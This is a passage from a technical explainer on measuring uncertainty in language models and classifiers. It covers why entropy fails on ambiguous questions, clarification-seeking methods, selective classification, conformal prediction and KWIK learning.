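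These measures can contradict each other, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with a small Qwen model. On a math question, its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, but its hidden state resembled those of uncertain cases. On an opinion question, the model spread probability over many phrasings of the same view.

### Why the usual measures need a single right answer

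Most of these methods treat a spread of answers as a sign of trouble. According to Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, this is justified only when a question has one right answer. They treat each distinct answer as a class, with $p$ for the model's probabilities and $p^*$ for the true ones. The model's expected log loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p(y) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

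The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how ambiguous the question is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the model's error, which Tomov and colleagues call its epistemic uncertainty.

When an input has one right answer, the ambiguity is zero and the error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. If the model's entropy is high, the error must be substantial. For example, if a model splits its probability between two answers with an entropy of 0.67, neither answer gets more than 0.6, so the error is at least $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$.

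A low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, since a model can be confidently wrong. But each confident mistake adds a large loss, so a model with a low average loss cannot make many. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 and the model assigns at least 95% probability to one answer on 60% of the questions. Each mistake on those questions has a loss of at least $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, so such mistakes can make up at most 10% of all questions, or a sixth of the confident ones.

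Neither guarantee holds when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues use the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", for which they estimate true probabilities of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that matches these probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 and no error. A model that gives "Elsa" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06 but an error of 0.89. Ranking the two models by entropy would wrongly suggest that the second has the smaller error.

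No formula can solve this using the answer probabilities alone, because the same probabilities can have different errors. Any probabilities a model gives to $K$ answers could be exactly right, in which case the error is zero. But the least likely answer has a probability of at most $1/K$, so if it is the only right one, the error is at least $\ln K$.

The proof extends to ensembles, which measure epistemic uncertainty by how much their members disagree. If each member puts all its probability on a different answer, and those answers are equally likely to be right, disagreement is at its maximum even though the ensemble's average prediction matches the true probabilities. This example depends on defining epistemic uncertainty as the error of the average. Members that contradict each other still show that training did not produce a single rule, even if their errors cancel.

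### How far the measures fall

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the key words of the question. A language model checked that each passage stated the fact. They found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives the probabilities above. The new versions, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions respectively. Counts from a second, larger collection of text gave similar distributions.

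The researchers then measured how well each method ranks questions by the model's true error. The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger error gets the higher uncertainty, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the scores for semantic entropy. TriviaQA is a collection of quiz questions with one answer each.

| Model | Version | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
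|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Base | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The score for an ensemble of the three base models fell from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.58 on AmbigQA* and 0.51 on MAQA*. Probes trained on hidden states scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on the two ambiguous collections. Another method, designed for questions with several answers, checks whether adding earlier answers to the prompt changes the next one. It did little better than semantic entropy. Scores fell further as questions became more ambiguous, and on the most ambiguous questions several methods ranked the errors in reverse, as in the Frozen example.

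This test's weak point is its definition of error. A model that always answers "Elsa" has a large error by this measure, even though every answer is correct. It is also not obvious that a model should name Elsa twice as often as Anna just because Wikipedia does. Tomov and colleagues reply that a perfect model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, though they acknowledge that nobody has shown this for real language models. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested, and the size of the fall may be different in those, although the proofs apply to any model.

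### The same question in three versions

A test that counts right and wrong answers avoids the objection about frequencies. *Why Don't You Know?* builds one from 539 sets of three matched questions, which differ only in the source of the uncertainty. The first version has a single answer. The second has several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third, underspecified version leaves out information that the model needs. For example, a question about the first club to win three European football tournaments refers to "those tournaments" instead of naming them. GPT-5 wrote drafts, and graduate students checked every question. The students edited or rejected 244 of the 592 underspecified drafts, often because GPT-5 had removed too much or too little context.

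The study applied 16 methods to five models. A response to an underspecified question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. To score a method, one discards the model's responses in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect discarding:

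$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{method}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose that two of four answers are right. Discarding zero, one, two and three answers in the perfect order gives accuracies of 50%, 67%, 100% and 100%, which average 79%. Random discarding gives 50% on average. A method that discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gives 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%, which average 67%. With the unrounded averages as the areas, this method's score is 4/7, or about 0.57.

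The table gives average scores across the five models for one method of each main type. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning, performed best on single-answer questions.

| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and underspecified | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
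| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every method did worse on average when a second source of uncertainty was present, but for opposite reasons. One is that having several valid answers makes the measured uncertainty too high. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ correct answers, each gets $1/N$, and the measured uncertainty is $\ln N$. A model that can name eight desert animals therefore has the same measured uncertainty as one guessing among eight answers to a question with only one correct answer. Methods that sample answers have the same problem, because they treat different correct answers as disagreement.

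Some smaller models were less affected. Seven of the 16 methods scored slightly higher for Qwen 2.5 14B when several answers were valid, and four did for Llama 3.1 8B. These models may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeated it, which would make them look more certain.

Missing context makes uncertainty estimates too low. A model usually answers an underspecified question according to one reading, and does so consistently. Its samples agree and its token probabilities stay high because its answers don't reflect the other readings. A vague answer that fits several readings can also have a high probability.

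"Too low" here means lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. The measures still helped somewhat to identify underspecified questions, as GPT-4.1's results show. It answered 511 of the 539 single-answer questions correctly and never asked for clarification, so 95% of its errors in the mixed test came from underspecified questions. The study's figures imply that its stated confidence was lower for an underspecified question than for a correctly answered clear one in about 65% of comparisons. Its confidence was lower for a wrong answer to a clear question than for a correct one in 92% of comparisons.

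Five other models almost never asked for clarification either. The rate was 3.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7% for Qwen 2.5 14B and zero for the other three. The paper describes these responses as uninstructed, but its prompt included the instruction "Provide only the answer - no introductions, explanations, or extra text". A model that follows instructions would be unlikely to reply with a question, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models ask for clarification in normal conversations. The drop in the confidence scores is more informative, although the five models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer current.

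### Exact probabilities for newer models

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on questions whose correct probabilities are known exactly. Each question describes an invented world in which a fixed rule decides the outcome, but leaves out some of the facts that the rule uses.

In the peer-review task, a model reads a memo about a fictional paper and estimates the chance of acceptance. The rule gives the paper points for eight qualities and adds a random adjustment between −5 and 5. It accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5, unless the work has a serious flaw. The memo never includes the adjustment, and in the version used to compare models it also leaves out the paper's novelty. For a theory paper, novelty adds 0, 1.7 or 3.4 points. If the other qualities add up to 10.0, the possibilities are:

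| Novelty | Probability | Points before adjustment | Adjustment needed | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 48% | 10.0 | 2 or more | 5% |
| Substantial | 27% | 11.7 | 0 or more | 86% |
| Major | 25% | 13.4 | −1 or more | 95% |

Weighting the last column by the second gives 49%. This is the correct answer for anyone who has only the memo, even though the rule would give a definite accept or reject if all the facts were known. The credit-risk task works the same way. A company defaults if its resources fall short of its obligations, and the memo leaves out its cash reserves. Both tasks also include irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper.

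The memo doesn't state the rule, so Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 other memos with their outcomes. They then measured the average KL divergence between the correct probabilities and each model's. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in credit risk. More expensive models did not always have lower divergence.

More examples did not always help. On the peer review task, the divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model than Terra, rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Based on the task's published entropy figures, a forecaster that ignored the memos and always stated the overall acceptance rate of 24% would have a divergence of about 0.36. Luna did much better than this baseline with no examples, but worse with 50.

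Luna's estimates improved with examples in the credit-risk task, so the effect is not general. Luna's results also varied considerably between random draws of cases. For comparison, the researchers tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability instead of text. Its divergence in peer review fell from 0.248 to 0.203 over the same range. One possible explanation for Luna's decline, which the experiment did not test, is that each example shows only an acceptance or a rejection, never a probability, so a model that searches for a rule to fit every example may become overconfident.

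ProbabilityBench tests whether a model can assign the right probability to an uncertain outcome, but not whether it would notice on its own that the memo lacks a crucial fact and ask for it.

### Signs that models can detect ambiguity

Tang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Su and Cardie in which language models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked directly, but answered it anyway in ordinary use. On the matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, stated confidence was the best of the 16 methods for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B when the test included underspecified questions. The score for GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.305, so size alone doesn't produce this ability.

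Hidden states also contain information about ambiguity that a model's answers don't show. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested ways to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones in AmbigQA, using Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a simple probe of a middle layer scored 0.73, while semantic entropy scored 0.54. On TriviaQA, both scored only 0.56.

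They used these signals to build a separate ambiguity detector and combined it with two error predictors, one trained on clear questions and one on ambiguous questions. If $\hat{a}$ is the detector's estimate that a question is ambiguous, the combined prediction is

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat{a}\,E_{\text{ambiguous}},$$

where each $E$ is the output of one predictor. A wide spread of answers can then count as strong evidence of an error on a clear question and weak evidence on an ambiguous one. The table shows prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3 14B:

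| Data set | Uncertainty measures | No ambiguity information | Detector's estimate | Annotated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The detector improved every score, although it was only moderately accurate, at 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Its estimates often helped even more than the annotated labels it was meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

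The detector's estimates may also contain clues other than ambiguity about whether an answer is wrong. One of the six measures, used alone on TriviaQA, improved from 0.204 to 0.568 with the detector but fell to 0.196 with the labels, so ambiguity itself can hardly explain the improvement. When the predictor had all six measures, the labels added only 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA, which probably better reflects how much knowing about ambiguity helps. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final scores, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

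Predicting errors is also a different task from deciding when to ask the user. One of the questions was how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer is 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The predictor estimated a 73.8% chance that the model's answer was wrong when it used semantic entropy alone, and almost zero in a version that used the detector. The lower estimate is reasonable under the study's rules, because either number counts as correct. But a user who wanted the other number would still get the wrong answer, and in the matched-question study any direct answer to an underspecified question would count as an error.

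### When to ask for clarification

Since answer probabilities alone cannot separate ambiguity from a lack of knowledge, several methods change the question and observe what happens. They generate possible clarifications $C$ of a question $x$ and compare the answers $Y$ before and after. The entropy of the answers then divides in the same way as an ensemble's, with clarifications in place of ensemble members:

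$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that a clarification would remove, and the second is what would remain. Suppose a model is asked who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book, and its answers are split evenly between Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson. If it becomes certain when the question specifies the 1967 or the 2016 film, all the uncertainty came from the question, and asking the user which film they meant would help. If its answers stay evenly split for both films, the model doesn't know who voiced the snake in either one, and asking would not help.

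This approach also addresses the failure on underspecified questions. A model that always assumes the 2016 film gives consistent answers to the original question, but its answer changes when a clarification names the 1967 film. The method misses this uncertainty if the model that writes the clarifications omits the 1967 film.

Users can't tell from a total uncertainty score what they need to clarify. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) divide the total among the unclear phrases in the question. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went to make a deposit. "The man" could be a customer or a robber, and "the bank" could be a building or the side of a river. The two ambiguities are connected, because if the man is a bank robber, "the bank" can't plausibly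 mean a riverbank.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, handle such connections by averaging each phrase's contribution over every order in which one could clarify the phrases. Suppose clarifying the man alone removes 0.6 bits of uncertainty, clarifying the bank alone removes 0.5, and clarifying both removes 0.8. The man contributes 0.6 if clarified first and 0.3 if clarified second, for an average of 0.45. The bank's average is 0.35, and the two add up to the full 0.8. Because the man's average is higher, the system can ask about the man first. Lee and colleagues report that this approach detects ambiguous questions better than earlier methods, and they also used it to find vague statements in conversations between doctors and patients.

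Tang and colleagues instead estimate which valid answers a particular model can produce. Their method, CircleClar, first asks the model to list all plausible answers. For each one, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer. If it lists Scarlett Johansson, for example, it might write a question about the 2016 film. The model then answers each clarified question several times, and the method keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The system abstains if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks for clarification if two or more remain.

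CircleClar recovered the valid answers better than the alternatives in seven of 12 combinations of model and data set. The check removed many invalid answers, especially for small models. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9 out of 100 with the full procedure and 68.5 when asked once to list the answers. An older method based on clarifications scored 77.9.

CircleClar was also the best method overall for choosing between answering, asking and abstaining. Prompting the models with the same decision rule, without making them list answers first, brought little consistent improvement. This fits Su and Cardie's finding, because the models could often produce the alternatives but did not use them when deciding how to respond.

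A model that reliably repeats a factual error will still pass the method's check, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Counting answers also does not distinguish an underspecified question from a clear one with many acceptable answers. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal could list camels and scorpions and write a precise question for each. Under the rule, it would then ask the user for an unnecessary clarification.

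### Post-training and reasoning

After learning to predict text, most language models go through post-training, in which developers teach them to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer or reason at length before answering. Tomov and colleagues tested each model before and after instruction tuning, which allows a rough comparison. On single-answer questions, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama. On AmbigQA*, the scores for Gemma and Qwen fell by about 0.1 and Llama's barely changed.

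One possible reason for the decline is mode collapse, in which post-training makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Sampling the model repeatedly then reveals little about the alternatives. An ensemble compares different models, so it would still reveal disagreement if each model always repeated one answer. Consistent with this, the ensemble's score on single-answer questions was slightly higher with the tuned models (0.87) than with the base models (0.85).

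Developers can also give models extra training to preserve a range of valid answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested versions of Llama and Qwen trained this way. These models' errors were only marginally easier to predict, and the ambiguity detector still helped predict them.

For reasoning models, the most direct evidence comes from an additional experiment in *Why Don't You Know?* with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI doesn't reveal the token probabilities of these models, so the experiment used only stated confidence and comparisons of sampled answers. The table sets two of the methods beside the results for GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering:

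| Model | Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Stated confidence | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| GPT-5.4 | Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.6 | Stated confidence | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | Similarity of sampled answers | 0.468 | 0.167 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.4 | Similarity of sampled answers | 0.690 | 0.269 | 0.397 |
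| GPT-5.6 | Similarity of sampled answers | 0.623 | 0.180 | 0.202 |

The newer models still have the same problems, but the performance of stated confidence dropped much less when the test included underspecified questions. Its score fell by 0.048 for GPT-5.4 and 0.091 for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.550 for GPT-4.1. Stated confidence was also the best of the five methods tested on both reasoning models. GPT-5.6, though newer, scored lower than GPT-5.4 throughout the table. The three models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the improvement. The experiment did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which were released later.

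Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not make models more likely to abstain. *Why Don't You Know?* cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions. According to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on these questions.

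## Can a classifier be made to decline ambiguous cases reliably?

A classifier can decline ambiguous inputs reliably only under conditions that are hard to meet in practice. A confidence threshold works if the classifier's confidence is accurate on ambiguous inputs, but it often isn't. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels, guarantees how often the set contains the true label, but only on average over all inputs. KWIK learning can rule out mistakes, provided its candidate rules include a correct one.

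### Chow's rule

The simplest design answers when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold and refers other inputs to a person. Chow's rule sets the threshold from the penalties for a wrong answer and a referral. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a referral has a penalty of $c$, the classifier should refer every input on which its chance of being right is below $1-c$. For a referral penalty of 0.1, the threshold is 90%. This rule picks the option with the lower expected penalty for every input, so no other rule with the same information can have a lower average penalty. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

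The rule requires the true probability that an answer is correct, but a classifier has only its own estimate. If its confidence on an ambiguous input is 96%, it answers, because the expected loss appears to be 0.04, below the 0.1 for a referral. If it is right on only 60% of such inputs, the real expected loss is 0.4, four times that of a referral.

The earlier example of 1,000 test inputs shows the effect on the total. The classifier had a confidence of 95% on 900 clear inputs, of which it got 99% right, and 96% on 100 ambiguous ones, of which it got 60% right. If the person who receives the referrals is always right, the costs are:

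| Rule | Inputs referred | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer if stated confidence is below 90% | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Refer if stated confidence is below 95.5% | 900 clear | 40 | 130 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Refer if the true probability is below 90% | 100 ambiguous | 9 | 19 |

Raising the threshold makes this classifier worse than no classifier, because it refers the easy inputs and keeps the hard ones. This example is extreme, but real classifiers have a milder version of the problem. Tao and colleagues found that the error in a classifier's confidence is largest where annotators disagree most, which is where a threshold should refer inputs.

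### The limits of selective classification

A selective classifier is one that can decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener described the trade-off between the two in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the idea to deep networks in 2017, with a method that chooses the confidence threshold for answering so that the error rate on answered inputs stays below a target with high probability.

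A developer can get such a guarantee by testing the threshold on labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on. If the true error rate on answered inputs is $r$, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $m$ answers is $(1-r)^m$. For an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 answers, this is about 5%. A developer who sees no mistakes in 3,000 answers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best needs a stricter test, because one of them may do well by luck. The guarantee covers only the average error rate on inputs from the same source as the test inputs.

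Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall short of an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers ahead of its mistakes. If a classifier's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, the ideal selective accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \leq a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 95.1%, so at 90% coverage it could ideally reach 100% by declining every input it would get wrong. If it declines the 100 inputs with the lowest confidence, it declines only clear ones and gets 852 of the remaining 900 right. That is 94.7%, slightly worse than answering everything. Declining the ambiguous inputs instead would give 99%. Ranking the inputs in the wrong order therefore accounts for 4.3 of the 5.3 percentage points between this result and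 the ideal. The remaining percentage point is due to chance and can't be removed without more information about the inputs.

Rabanser and Papernot list several other causes of the gap, including models too weak for the task, small test sets and distribution shift. They also prove that the gap is at most the sum of separate error terms, but this limit is less useful because the sum can be large even for a perfect classifier. With two classes, their term for a model's weakness equals 1 whenever the model gives a correct "no" with certainty.

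In their experiments, Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, answered 59.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Its selective accuracy averaged 10.7 points below the ideal across all levels of coverage. The gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of questions and 31.6 points on the noisiest quarter. The overall gap was 8.2 points for a larger version of the model. The researchers sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are difficult rather than ambiguous. In image tests, the gap was also largest for the photographs that annotators disagreed about most.

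Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the ideal classifier would have to know in advance which of the 100 blurred photographs the next person will call a dog. A fairer goal is to rank all ambiguous inputs low.

### Whether better calibration helps

Better calibration does little to improve the ranking of inputs by confidence. If a correction changes the confidence values but not their order, the classifier declines the same inputs at any given coverage. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes, but only with unusual scores. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs whose scores are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At a temperature of 1, the confidence is 57.6% for the first input and 51.2% for the second. At a temperature of 3, it is 41.1% for the first and 42.8% for the second, which reverses their order.

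In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) but hardly changed the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their outputs can change how inputs rank by confidence. Some calibration methods make selection worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every input in a bin the same confidence, so the classifier can only choose among them at random.

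Calibration still matters for Chow's rule because the rule compares confidence with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a classifier that assigns 92% confidence to inputs it gets right 85% of the time will answer them when it should refer them. Recalibration corrects this. But correcting the average confidence does not help when the classifier ranks inputs wrongly by confidence. In the earlier example, temperature scaling on annotator distributions gave clear and ambiguous inputs the same confidence of 95.1%, so the classifier would still answer all of them at a 90% threshold.

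Developers can check for ranking errors by training a second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network does better than the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information that the confidence leaves out. Rabanser and Papernot found that this gained little on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, the second network could improve considerably on the classifier's own confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but not on an ensemble's confidence.

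None of this protects a classifier from unfamiliar inputs. The gap grew as the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital. The researchers conclude that selective classifiers also need a way to detect distribution shift.

### Declining where people would disagree

Khurana and colleagues tried to find disputed inputs directly. They trained the language model RoBERTa on sentence pairs with labels decided by vote, and a small second network on the 100 votes per pair in ChaosNLI. For a new pair, the second network predicts how people would vote, and the system declines to answer if RoBERTa's probabilities are far from that prediction. With this rule alone, the system would still answer when both networks predict an even split, so the researchers also counted high entropy in RoBERTa's own probabilities as a reason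 to decline.

The test used 312 sentence pairs. To reach 90% accuracy, a system that relied on RoBERTa's confidence could answer only 8% of the pairs, while the new system could answer about 36%. At 80% accuracy, the figures were 62% and 76%.

The improvement depended on having many votes. For hate speech, no data set had more than five labels per post, so Khurana and colleagues modeled individual annotators who had each labeled more than 2,000 posts. At 90% accuracy, the system answered 69.8% of posts, compared with 69.3% for ordinary confidence. It did better on posts from other collections, and on one, the chance that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one rose from 56% to 82%. However, the researchers reported results for whichever group of annotators worked best on each collection, so these figures are probably optimistic.

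### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels. A system can then answer if the set contains one label and refer the input to a person if it contains several. The method works with any trained classifier. For a target of 95%, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 999 labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
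2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With $n$ examples and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the set is "cat or dog". A photograph with a probability of 0.96 for cat gets the set "cat".

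The proof assumes nothing about how good the classifier is. If the new input were also scored, using its true label, there would be 1,000 scores to sort. If nothing distinguishes the new input from the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions. The set leaves out the true label only if the score is in one of the last 50 positions, which has a probability of 5%. A poor classifier produces larger sets, with the same guarantee.

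The proof assumes that the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This assumption holds if a developer draws them all at random from the same source. It fails if lions appear only after the classifier is in use, or if an army disguises its tanks once it learns about the classifier. Taylor and colleagues considered exchangeability only slightly weaker than the usual assumption that examples are independent and come from the same distribution.

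### What a coverage guarantee leaves out

In conformal prediction, coverage means how often the set contains the true label, and the guarantee concerns the average over all inputs. If nine tenths of the inputs are clear and one tenth are ambiguous, a coverage of 98% on the clear ones and 68% on the ambiguous ones meets a target of 95%:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.95$$

The ambiguous tenth then accounts for 32 of every 50 misses.

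The classifier from the earlier example does even worse. With a target of 94%, its threshold would normally be 0.05, and every set would contain only the top label, so the system would refer none of the ambiguous inputs. Coverage would be 95.1% overall, which meets the target, but only 60% on the ambiguous inputs. A conformal predictor that outputs one label for most ambiguous inputs will miss its target only if those inputs are common enough to pull average coverage below it. Taylor and colleagues expected the predictor to output several labels for most ambiguous inputs because they thought it would otherwise miss its target.

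The guarantee also doesn't necessarily hold for single-label sets considered separately. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 sets contain one label, the other 200 contain two, and all the two-label sets include the true label. The 50 misses allowed at 95% coverage could then all be among the 800 inputs that the system answers, giving an error rate of 6.25% on those inputs.

A developer who has a rule for identifying ambiguous inputs beforehand, and enough labelled examples of them, can calculate a separate threshold for that group. The same proof then guarantees 95% coverage within the group. Multicalibration has the same two requirements.

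### Prediction sets and voted labels

Voted labels weaken the guarantee further. Suppose 60% of people call each blurred photograph a cat, and the classifier correctly gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. With voted labels, every calibration photograph has the label "cat" and a score of 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4 and every set contains only "cat". The sets always contain the voted label, but they contain a randomly chosen person's label only 60% of the time. If the developer instead labels each photograph with one randomly chosen person's answer, about 40% of the scores are 0.6. The threshold rises to 0.6, and every set contains both labels.

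Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found the same problem in a classifier for 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case. The researchers turned each ranking into shares by giving the first choice a weight of 1, the second a weight of 1/2 and so on, then scaling the weights to add up to 1. If a dermatologist ranked eczema first and psoriasis second, eczema got two thirds and psoriasis one third.

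The target coverage was 73%, close to how often the classifier's top three conditions included the voted one. Sets calibrated on voted labels met this target for voted labels. When measured against the dermatologists' shares, however, their coverage fell short by about 10 percentage points on average, and it was 62% in one split of the data. Some sets left out melanoma, a dangerous cancer, even though dermatologists had listed it.

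The correction, called Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random from the shares for each calibration case. With ten draws per case, average coverage rose to 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. A doctor may find sets that large more useful as a shortlist than as a signal of when the classifier can answer alone.

Drawing one label per case preserves the original guarantee, but the result depends heavily on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per case makes the result more stable but repeats each case, so the examples are no longer exchangeable. For this version, Stutz and colleagues could prove only that the error rate is at most twice the allowed rate, so a coverage target of 73% guarantees at least 46%. In their experiments, coverage still stayed close to the target. They also give a version with a guarantee close to the target, but it requires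 setting aside some of the calibration cases for a second step. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the full guarantee for several draws by combining the evidence from them differently.

The coverage of the corrected sets is still an average, so it can be too low for the most disputed cases.

### The KWIK game

KWIK learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, requires every answer the learner gives to be correct within a fixed tolerance. The inputs may come from any source, but one of the learner's hypotheses must be the true rule. For each input, the learner either answers or outputs "don't know" and receives a label. It may output "don't know" only a limited number of times. When the labels contain no errors, a simple elimination algorithm meets these requirements. It answers if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it outputs "don't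 know" and discards every hypothesis that contradicts the label it receives.

For the tank photographs, suppose that one hypothesis classifies by the type of tank and the other calls every tank in a bright picture Soviet:

| Picture | Tank-type rule | Brightness rule | Learner's output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | None |
| American tank, cloudy | American | American | American | None |
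| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | Don't know | The label "American" eliminates the brightness rule |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | Eliminated | Soviet | None |

The learner outputs "don't know" once and makes no mistakes. In general, with $N$ hypotheses, it outputs "don't know" at most $N-1$ times. It does this only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the label it then receives eliminates at least one of them. No label eliminates the true rule, so at most $N-1$ hypotheses can be eliminated. The learner's answers are always correct because it answers only when all the remaining hypotheses, including the true rule, agree.

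A learner may need that many questions. Suppose the true rule is a brightness cutoff and the learner has 1,000 possible cutoffs to choose from. If the pictures arrive from darkest to brightest and the true cutoff is the highest, each picture may eliminate only the lowest remaining cutoff, so finding the true one takes 999 questions.

A learner that is allowed a few mistakes could always give the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses support, and find out afterward whether it was right. Each mistake would eliminate at least half the remaining hypotheses, so with 1,000 hypotheses it could make at most nine mistakes. In the worst case, avoiding those nine mistakes takes 999 questions, which is worthwhile only if one mistake is worse than asking 111 questions.

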